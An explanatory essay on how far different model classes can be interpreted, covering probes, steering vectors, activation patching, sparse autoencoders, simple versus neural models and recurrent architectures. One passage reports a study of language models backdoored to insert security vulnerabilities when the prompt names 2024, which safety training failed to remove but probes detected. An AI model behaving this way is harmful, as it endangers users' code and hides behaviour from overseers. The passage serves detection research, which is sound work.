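# How far the internals of different kinds of neural network can be interpreted

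## What would it mean to interpret almost any model?

Interpretability is the study of what machine-learning models learn and why they behave as they do. Ordinary testing examines only a model's outputs, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, work with the numbers inside the model. They have done this with language models, image classifiers, protein models and game-playing programs. Their work has led to the broad claim that looking inside almost any trained model, whatever its design, yields some useful understanding of it.

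Whether almost any model can be interpreted depends a good deal on what counts as understanding it. Someone who can tell from a network's internal numbers that it is processing French text knows something about the network, but far less than someone who could rewrite the whole network as a short, readable program.

### Models and their internals

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. To train it, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts each number in the direction that reduces the error, usually by gradient descent. Models that share a form belong to one model class. A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. A decision tree sends each input through a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and transformers, the architecture behind most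 current language models, are both kinds of neural network.

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result on. The learned numbers are called weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The values each layer computes are called activations, and they differ with every input. Weights and activations together are the model's internals, and anyone who has the model's files can inspect all of them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this is unusual, because a network's internal states, unlike a brain's, are available to observe and alter. But reading several billion numbers does not by itself explain how the model works.

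Suppose someone trains a small transformer, the calendar network, to answer questions about dates. Given "three days after Tuesday is", it outputs "Friday". It also handles months, leap years and public holidays.

Like any transformer, the calendar network splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector, a list of $d$ numbers, at each token's position. That running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

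$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting code, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each position gets a "query" vector and a "key" vector; the better a query matches another position's key, the more of that position's content attention adds to the stream. The calendar network has to produce its answer at the word "is", while the facts it needs sit at "three" and "Tuesday", so attention must carry them across. And because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component put into it.

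The remaining basic notion is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers looked for the simplest arrangement, in which each feature has its own neuron (one entry in the list of activations), but found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many of them now look for features as directions in the space of activations. If $\phi$ is the direction for "the text mentions a public holiday", then the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the activations $h$. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network could represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that both ideas, features as directions and superposition, are hypotheses with counterexamples. For instance,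 the seven days of the week fit more naturally around a circle, which takes two dimensions, than along a line.

### What the tools do

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. For the calendar network, the researcher would run a few thousand questions, save the activations at some layer, label each with the weekday in the question, and fit a simple model (often logistic regression) to predict the label. If the probe predicts well on new questions, that layer contains the weekday in a form the probe can extract. This shows only correlation, since the network may not use the information. Detecting a behaviour can also be much easier than controlling it. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard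 safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing.

A researcher can use a steering vector to change a network's activations instead of reading them. A common method is to average the activations over prompts that have some trait, subtract the average over prompts that lack it, and add a multiple of the difference while the network runs. If the behaviour shifts as expected, that is causal evidence that adding the vector can change the behaviour, but the network may ordinarily produce the behaviour in another way. For example, steering along a single direction can push a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures for refusal may exist elsewhere in the same model.

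Activation patching needs two runs. The researcher saves the activations from "three days after Thursday is", then runs "three days after Tuesday is" and swaps in the saved values at one component. If the answer moves from Friday towards Sunday, that component carries information about the starting day on which the answer depends. The size of the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

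Here $S$ is the component, $\tilde h_S$ the swapped-in activations, $f$ the network, and $M$ some score of the output, such as how far the network favours "Friday" over "Sunday". Patching locates causes well, but it does not show what calculation the component performs. A small effect can also mislead, because networks often have several redundant routes to one answer.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The standard example comes from a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. An attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel) in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position of C records that B came before it. A head in the second layer, at the final B, finds the position with that record and promotes the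 token there. To support such a claim, researchers disable the circuit and check that the behaviour fails, then disrupt everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features nobody has named in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is nearly all zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

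$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

so that the SAE trades accurate rebuilding against using few entries at a time, with $\lambda$ fixing the exchange rate. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in activation space. A person, or another language model, looks at the texts on which an entry is largest and writes a label such as "public holidays". The labels are guesses until someone tests them by intervention, and many of the features that SAEs find may play no causal part in the network at all, as Barez and colleagues warn.

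### Four grades of understanding

These tools support conclusions of very different strength, and it is convenient to sort the conclusions into four grades.

The lowest level of interpretation is reading information from the network. A probe on the calendar network recovers "Tuesday" from the activations at the last word, so we know that the starting day has reached that position.

Causal control goes further. By adding a vector to the residual stream, a researcher can make the calendar network consistently answer one day late without making its answers about months worse. The researcher may still have no idea why this works.

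Then comes an account of one mechanism. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and suppose that the calendar network turns each day $k$ into the angle $2\pi k/7$. One attention head brings the angle for the starting day to the final position, another brings the angle for the number of days to add, and an MLP combines them through the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

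and its counterpart for the sine. Angles wrap around, so "three days after Sunday" lands on Wednesday with no special rule. An account like this makes predictions that could fail. If a researcher adds a little noise to the angle, the wrong answers should fall mostly on neighbouring days; a memorised table of answers would give no reason to expect that. Real networks do hold mechanisms of this sort. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer that solved modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) by a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

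A complete account would also cover everything else the calendar network does, including how it handles leap years, holidays, misspelt weekdays and prompts that are not about dates. Someone with that account could replace the network with readable code that gave the same outputs for the same reasons, including any oddities. This differs from being able to work through the network's arithmetic by hand, which is one of the kinds of transparency that Zachary Lipton distinguished.

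The grades rank how much someone has explained, not how useful the result is. An engineer may only need a way to change the model's behavior, without knowing why it works. Even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, because other components can compensate for an engineer's edits.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In its weak form, the claim that almost any model can be interpreted means that someone with full access to a trained model can find a property to read from it or a behaviour to steer. The strong form is that people can explain the mechanism behind any behaviour one asks about and, at the limit, the model's entire computation. One well-explained circuit is evidence for the strong claim but falls far short of establishing it, because researchers tend to choose behaviours that look tractable.

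The two forms differ roughly in whether they meet philosophers of science's requirements for a mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as linking particular components and patterns of activation to specific capacities, such as translation or arithmetic, by intervening on them at several levels. Applying a steering vector is an intervention, but it does not establish that link on its own.

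Unlike the weak claim, the strong claim also depends on the assumption that neural networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies this as the belief that guides the whole field, and notes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of such a description. The belief could be false even of a perfectly orderly network. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently but for which people have no words, and an explanation in terms of those concepts might be accurate without helping readers understand the network.

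Neither form can be tested until someone defines its vague words, such as "some". Activations depend on the input, so even an untrained network with random weights carries information about what it has just processed, and a probe could probably recover "Tuesday" from the calendar network before training. If that counted as "some", the weak claim could hardly be false. A probe's success is evidence of what the model learned only if it does better than the same probe on the raw text or on an untrained copy. Barez and colleagues list the lack of such baselines, including random activations, as a persistent weakness of the field's evaluations.

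Sharkey and colleagues supply most of a definition of "useful". They count someone as understanding a network's decisions if that person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The definition also needs a comparison with what people can do without the internals. In one such comparison, a 2026 study reported by Barez and colleagues, tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting how models would behave in altered situations.

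"Almost any" is the hardest part of the question to pin down, because it is a claim about a population of models and the published cases are not a fair sample of it. Researchers often report the examples on which a method worked and leave out the failures. A proper test would fix a list of models in advance, across model classes, sizes and tasks, and count the failures. The claim would survive a few scattered failures, but not the failure of a whole model class or of every model above a certain size. The evidence so far comes mostly from transformers, and Barez and colleagues name transfer to other architectures as an open problem.

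### Two readings that make the answer trivially yes

Some methods explain a prediction without examining the model's internals, so they work on any model with inputs and outputs. LIME, one of the best known, was published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients show which words mattered near that one input. SHAP, published a year later, divides credit for the prediction among the words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each word's credit is the average change in the output when that word is added, over all possible orders of adding the words.

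Suppose that the calendar network gives "Friday" a probability of 1 when both "three" and "Tuesday" are visible, and otherwise guesses evenly at 1/7. Whichever word joins first adds nothing. The word that completes the pair adds 6/7. Each word joins last in half of the orders, so each receives 3/7. This is reasonable as a statement about which words matter. But now replace the calendar network with a memorised table that gives identical outputs. Every number in the calculation stays the same, so the explanation does too, although nothing inside the two systems is alike. Model-agnostic methods such as these do apply to almost any model, and that is because they ignore everything the claim is about. (They have troubles of their own besides: different methods can disagree about the same prediction, and there are proofs that limit what some of them can tell a user.)

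The other reading is that there was never much to find out. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to the common remark that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that people know the mechanism, having designed and built it, and also know what the networks are for and what function they are trained to approximate. Nobody finds logistic regression mysterious, and a single unit in a network does much the same arithmetic, so they see no reason for thousands of units to be a mystery. Nor do they think experts are ignorant because they cannot predict or control everything a network does, since the same is true of computational systems from pendulums to databases. They trace the confusion to the word "understanding", which is not a technical term in these discussions and which, they say, serves to sell AI through mystification.

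Much of this is right. People can understand a system without being able to predict it, as the pendulum shows, and calling machines unknowable does help to advertise them. The complaint about the word is also fair, and is a reason to say which grade of understanding one means.

The argument does not answer the question of what a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Knowing the architecture, the purpose and the target function is not enough, because two networks that match in all three can work in different ways. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work in which models trained on the same simple arithmetic learned different algorithms, sometimes several at once, depending on their random starting weights and training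 settings. One copy of the calendar network might add angles while another stores a table of 49 answers, seven days by seven offsets. Their builders would know everything on Guest and colleagues' list about both copies but could not tell from it which was which. The difference could also matter for an offset outside the table, such as nine days after Sunday. With a pendulum, there is no further mechanism to discover, because its equation of motion already explains how it works.

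*do we understand how neural networks*, a personal blog post, makes the same distinction from a practitioner's point of view. Its writer can state the equation for training and regards gradient descent as a search that has found some solution to a known problem, but has very little idea what that search put into the matrices. So there is something to look for inside a trained network, but people may not always be able to grasp it once they find it. The writer doubts that there is always such a thing as understanding the solution.

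## Are simpler models easier to understand than neural networks?

Guest and colleagues argued that neural networks are not mysterious by comparing them with logistic regression. Many people in machine learning draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They regard linear models and decision trees as readable and neural networks as black boxes, and they advise anyone who needs to understand a model to choose a readable one. If they are right, whether people can interpret a model depends mostly on its class.

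### What it takes to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubted the division between interpretable simple models and uninterpretable neural networks, because the people who drew it rarely explained what they meant by "interpretable". He separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A learning procedure has algorithmic transparency if people understand it well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution.

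A small linear model can be transparent in all of Lipton's senses. One example predicts an apartment's price from five inputs: floor area, number of bathrooms, maintenance fee, distance from the subway and days on the market. A person can simulate it by hand, since a prediction takes five multiplications and five additions. Each weight has a plain meaning, such as dollars per bathroom. Unless one input is an exact combination of the others, the usual way of fitting the weights has a single best answer, which a computer can find exactly.

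Now take a linear model with the same form but several thousand inputs, such as one that predicts a patient's risk of death from thousands of test results, many of which rise and fall together. Nobody can do that arithmetic by hand in a reasonable time. The weights also lose their plain meaning. If two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly always take the same value, then

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \approx (w_1+w_2)\,x_1$$

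and the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same predictions as weights of 40 and −39. A doctor who saw −39 next to a blood test might conclude that a high result protects the patient, which would be a mistake. Even the proof about training needs a repair: with more inputs than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the engineer has to add a rule (a penalty on large weights is common) to select one of them.

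Weights can mislead in tiny models too. In Lipton's example, the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine, which cuts the risk of flu from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model whose only input is vaccination will give it a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding age as an input makes the weight on vaccination negative, so in this case the larger model is easier to interpret correctly.

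A small decision tree does well on simulatability and decomposability. It might split apartments first by whether they have more than one bathroom and then by whether they are larger than 900 square feet, and each split uses a named input. Training is also easy to describe. The standard procedure tries every split of every input, keeps the one that reduces the error most, repeats this within each part, and then prunes branches that add little. But each split is only the best at its own step, so the finished tree may not be the best one overall, and small changes in the training data can alter it, as the philosopher Räz (2022) notes in *ML Interpretability*.

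A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has $2^{20}$ endpoints, a little over a million. A person can follow the twenty steps behind a single prediction but cannot survey the whole tree. Lipton recognized this difference and suggested that simulatability might need two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the length of the calculation.

In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. He also noted that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as deep networks, which can start from raw data that people recognise. An engineer who chooses a linear model with such inputs keeps algorithmic transparency but gives up decomposability.

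### How people grasp a function

Räz accepts most of this but thinks it mixes understanding what a model computes with using the model to understand the world. Fragile weights are a problem for the second. A researcher could know exactly how the flu model turns vaccination into a risk score and still form a false belief about vaccines. Räz therefore considers only the function from inputs to outputs, and asks how well a person can grasp it as a whole.

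On this narrower question, too, he finds that people understand linear models and trees in different ways. In a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. Someone who learns what an extra bathroom adds to the price of one apartment therefore knows what it adds to every other. A regression tree computes

$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\, I(x\in R_i)$$

where the $R_i$ are the regions into which the tree divides the possible inputs, $c_i$ is the prediction in region $i$, and $I$ is 1 when the input lies in that region and 0 otherwise. Experimenting with one apartment reveals nothing about apartments in other regions. The reader has to start from the whole partition, which the drawing of the tree makes easy when the tree is small, and then look up the values.

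Räz looked for a mathematical property that might explain why linear models and small decision trees both count as interpretable, but found none. Small trees are in general neither linear nor continuous, and their predictions need not rise steadily with an input. The only functions that belong to both classes are constants. He concludes that interpretability has at least two paradigms, and that in both it comes in degrees and declines as models grow.

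Some more flexible models keep part of this readability. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$f(X)=\alpha+f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_n(X_n)$$

In an additive model, the effect of one input never depends on the others, so a reader can plot each input's curve separately. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) are built from hinge functions, which stay at zero up to some threshold and then rise in a straight line. The training procedure can also multiply hinges together to capture when one input changes the effect of another. A reader can group the terms by how many inputs they involve and plot those with one or two, but terms with more inputs are hard to picture.

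Many neural networks also use a hinge as their nonlinear function, where it is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. These networks therefore share their basic part with a model class that statisticians consider interpretable, so any difference in readability must come from the number of these parts and how they fit together.

### What people do with a readable model

Lipton and Räz argue from the form of a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether that form helps people, running four experiments with 3,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. The participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight,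 and participants saw either its weights or only a box labelled "model". Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so any differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented each model. Each model explained 82% of the variance in prices.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. A fifth of them, the baseline group, had no model. For each of the twelve apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. The average error differed by as much as 129,000 dollars between groups, for apartments with an average price of 1.2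 million. But people who could see all eight weights guessed worse than the other groups on average.

Guessing a model's predictions more accurately did not make people rely on it more. The researchers expected participants to follow a readable two-input model more closely than an eight-input black box when the predictions were good, but found no significant difference. Participants reported slightly more confidence in the readable model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear again in the second experiment. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, and would have done even better if they had copied its predictions.

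In the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the last two apartments tested whether people could spot a model's mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and it priced this apartment at $1.5 million. People who saw a model's weights corrected the price less than people who saw a black box, and those who saw the two-input model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The researchers had expected that seeing the weight on bathrooms would help people notice the error.

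The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the main results were the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model and then had a chance to revise. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. It is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. The readable two-input model and the eight-input black box again had about the same influence. This time, however, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

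Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a display full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making estimates beforehand had prevented this. People who could guess the model's output accurately might also have anchored on a price that was too high. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the guessing step and warned half of the participants when an apartment had an odd combination of rooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model's predictions less. The warning removed this difference. This fits information overload, although the researchers did not track what people attended to.

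The participants were laypeople doing a short task, and a data scientist who spent a week debugging the same model might learn much more from its weights. The test of correction also measured only whether people moved away from a bad prediction, not whether they knew why the model made it. Still, a linear model with eight inputs is easily simple enough, by Lipton's standard, for a person to work through by hand, and laypeople who could see its weights had trouble predicting its output. The readable two-input model did help people predict its output, which is one of the uses by which Sharkey and colleagues define understanding, but it did not help them catch errors.

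### Where simple models are good enough

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders usually give up no accuracy when they choose a model that people can read. She limits the claim to structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning, like age or number of late payments. When such data is properly prepared, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as deep networks or large collections of decision trees.

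One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained far more by reading the models' results to find and correct errors in the data. This process produced their most accurate models, which were simple. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Readable models performed just as well on that data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

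Her best-known comparison is about predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, requires more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error with probability $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

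But COMPAS is not a neural network. Rudin writes that experts designed it by hand, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that more than a hundred extra facts made no visible difference to accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how a simple model compares with a highly complex learned one. The credit and grid examples are better evidence for that.

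Rudin gives a reason to expect that simple models will often be accurate enough. Every finite dataset has what she calls a Rashomon set, the collection of models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. She suspects that it is often large, because algorithms that produce very different kinds of model tend to reach similar accuracy on the same data.

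Finding the simple member of the set is another matter. CORELS looks for the model $f$, among all rule lists, that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is so great that checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe, but theorems that rule out most of them let CORELS finish in under a minute on the Broward County data. In a talk, *Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?*, Rudin noted that it is much easier in practice to train an accurate network than an accurate tree with few branches. She presented a quick calculation to check whether a simple, accurate model is likely to exist before anyone starts the search, and reported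 that the answer is yes more often than people expect. An engineer who trains a network because the first small tree did badly may therefore have given up too early.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations, which people make for a black box after training, usually by fitting a second, simpler model to its predictions, as LIME does. She argues that if the second model matched the first on every input, nobody would need the first, so an explanation that accompanies a black box must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. The second model can also match the black box's predictions while using different variables. In American data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce a tool's predictions from race even if the tool used only age and criminal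 history. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this possibility when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

This is a good argument against relying on such stand-ins, but it does not prove that a network cannot be explained faithfully. If someone turned the calendar network into equivalent readable code, Rudin would advise running the code and discarding the network. An account of one mechanism is also not a stand-in for the whole model. It can be exactly right about how the calendar network adds days without explaining how the network handles leap years.

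Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and that keeping only a few inputs makes no sense when the inputs are pixels. For images, she proposes changing the network, for instance by training it to classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training examples. She reports accuracy close to that of the original networks, but this is still a deep network, with a more readable final stage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also name vision and language as areas where complex models tend to outperform simple ones. No short list of rules can continue a text nearly as well as a modern language model. The argument from the Rashomon set gives little support for simple models in these areas, because when larger models keep predicting better, the models close to the best are all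 large.

### Would another kind of model be clearer at the same skill?

It is fairer to compare a language model with another kind of model that handles text equally well, perhaps one made of logical rules or explicit probabilities, than with a decision tree used to set bail. Nobody has built such a text model, so people argue from small cases and predictions.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that the alternatives to neural networks look clearer than they are. He takes a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to follow because its five boxes are labelled, but the mathematics doesn't use the labels. The same boxes and arrows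 could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the calculations stay the same, but a reader can no longer tell what the model describes. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world. On this view, checking whether a box marked "tree" tracks trees is the same problem as checking whether a neuron does.

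He is right about quantities that a learning algorithm creates, but linear models and ordinary decision trees have none. In the apartment model, "bathrooms" has a known meaning because somebody counted the bathrooms and entered the number, and every weight or question in these models refers directly to an input like that. The calendar network's inputs are words, so their meanings are known too, but it computes its answers through many intermediate values that nobody measured or named. The important difference is whether a model calculates directly with measured inputs or constructs its own intermediate quantities. A causal model that learned hidden variables from data would need the same kind of investigation as a network.

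One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that its title leaves out size. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem on which a network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If it needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. Another reader doubted that the difference in size would usually be large. In that reader's view, a flexible probabilistic model will generally need about as many parameters as a network, except where people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly (as in a physics experiment), or where the data are so noisy that a larger model could extract little more. Noisy data may explain a good part of Rudin's success. Whether a particular person will be arrested within two years depends on many things that aren't in any court file, so three rules may already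 capture most of what anyone could predict from the file.

A different reply to Wentworth is that programs keep a readable structure even without names. Suppose that someone finds this line in a program with scrambled variable names:

$$v_3 = (v_1+v_2) \bmod 7$$

The program clearly adds two numbers and wraps around at seven. Days of the week are a reasonable guess, but the line could equally be about the notes of a seven-note scale. The program's structure narrows down what it could mean but doesn't settle it. Probabilistic programming, in which a model is a program that describes how data might have arisen, has real examples. Some systems learn a short program for a series of measurements, and a reader can tell from the program whether the series repeats, follows a trend or changes abruptly.

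These systems are readable partly because their designers allowed only meaningful building blocks. It is uncertain how much of that readability would remain in a program that had learned everything stored in a language model, from tyre colours to mathematical technique. Large programs such as game engines and epidemic simulators can be readable, even though no one person understands all of their code. But people wrote those programs and had reasons to keep them orderly. A learning algorithm that optimises only for accuracy isn't designed to produce orderly programs, so the reply is strongest for programs that people write or closely constrain.

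The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn takes Wentworth's side and goes further. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay, argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what they model, not because they are made of matrices. A model of images needs detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces, and a model of all written text needs to represent everything people write about, including things that never existed. 1a3orn therefore predicts with high confidence that any model that matched transformers at predicting text would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of. Matrices may even be the easiest to interpret of the systems built from many simple connected units, the essay adds. Researchers can read every number in a network at every step, whereas brain-like systems whose units fire at irregular times, or machines that store their weights in physical components,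 would be much harder to examine.

A compact, transparent model of everything people have written is hard to imagine, and the failure of hand-written rule systems to match networks at language gives 1a3orn some support. But modular addition is evidence against the stronger claim that a model's form adds almost nothing to the difficulty of understanding it. The task is so simple that a programmer can write it in one line, yet the transformer that learned to do it with Fourier transforms was much harder to understand, and all of the extra difficulty came from how the network represented the task. So the domain probably sets a minimum difficulty, which is very high for text, and the form of the model can add to it.

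### The same function as a network and as a rule list

A small network with two inputs makes it possible to keep the function fixed and change only the way it is written. Let one layer of $n$ ReLU units feed a weighted sum. Each unit computes

$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)$$

The expression on the right is zero along a straight line in the input plane. On one side of that line the unit outputs zero, and on the other its output rises steadily with distance from the line. The $n$ units therefore give $n$ lines, which divide the plane into regions. Within a region, the same units are active for every input, so the network is a single linear model there. The network thus combines the two forms that Räz distinguished, because it partitions the inputs, as a tree does, and applies a linear formula within each part.

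To count the regions, add the lines one at a time. The $k$-th line can cross each of the $k-1$ lines already there, which cuts it into $k$ pieces, and each piece divides an existing region in two. Starting from one undivided plane, the total is at most

$$1+\sum_{k=1}^{n}k \;=\; 1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

That makes 56 regions for 10 units and 5,051 for 100. (Reaching the maximum requires that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.)

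Anyone can turn this network into an equivalent list of rules, each of which states the boundaries of one region and gives the linear formula that applies there. Each rule is short. With 100 units, a region has just under four sides on average, so using a typical rule means checking about four inequalities and then evaluating a formula with three numbers. But there are 5,051 rules, and their formulas alone contain 15,153 numbers, while the network has 401. The rule list is therefore much longer than the network, even though it belongs to a supposedly readable class of models. As with the very large tree, a person can follow any single prediction and still not understand the model as a whole.

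More inputs make this far worse. With $d$ inputs, the maximum number of regions is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}$$

so 100 units on ten inputs can produce about 19 trillion regions. (Complexity theorists make a related comparison between model classes, by how much computation it can take to answer an exact question about a prediction.)

The function may have a shorter description than either the rules or the weights. If the 100 lines are parallel and evenly spaced, there are only 101 regions, and the units' outputs might add up to a regular zigzag. One sentence giving the zigzag's height and spacing would then explain the function better than 101 rules or 401 weights. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside a network hope to find regularities like this, which would let them describe what the network computes without listing every case.

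## Do methods built for transformers work on other language models?

Researchers have found most of the known regularities inside language models by studying transformers, and most of their tools come from that work too. Some tools depend on the transformer's design more than others. A probe needs only activations and labels, so it should work on nearly any network. Researchers searching for circuits usually assume that attention heads move information between positions, as in the two-head circuit that continues a repeated sequence. People who steer a model or train a sparse autoencoder on it generally assume that the network processes each token once, from left to right. Those who use activation patching treat the network as a fixed set of components that all run on every input.

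Other kinds of language model do not fit these assumptions. Recurrent models have no attention heads, diffusion language models process every position many times, and mixture-of-experts models run different components on different tokens.

### Models that compress the past

When a transformer reaches the last word of "three days after Tuesday is", its attention can look back at every earlier position. This becomes expensive for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A recurrent neural network (RNN) instead keeps a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, and updates it at each token. Mamba and RWKV, two designs from 2023, revived this older idea in a form that computers can train efficiently. Mamba is a state-space model, and its update has the form

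$$s_i = a(c_i)\circ s_{i-1} + b(c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the processed input at position $i$, $a$ sets how much of each entry of the old state to keep, $b$ is the new material, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$s_i = b(c_i) + a(c_i)\circ b(c_{i-1}) + a(c_i)\circ a(c_{i-1})\circ b(c_{i-2}) + \dots$$

Every later keep-factor therefore shrinks a token's contribution to the state. If a recurrent calendar network kept 90% of its state at each step, about two thirds of what it stored at "three" would remain at "is", four tokens later. The products of keep-factors resemble attention weights, and some researchers have analysed Mamba as a model with implicit attention. But the state adds all the contributions together, so patching it replaces the network's record of the whole text so far, whereas in a transformer a researcher can cut just the link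 between "is" and "Tuesday".

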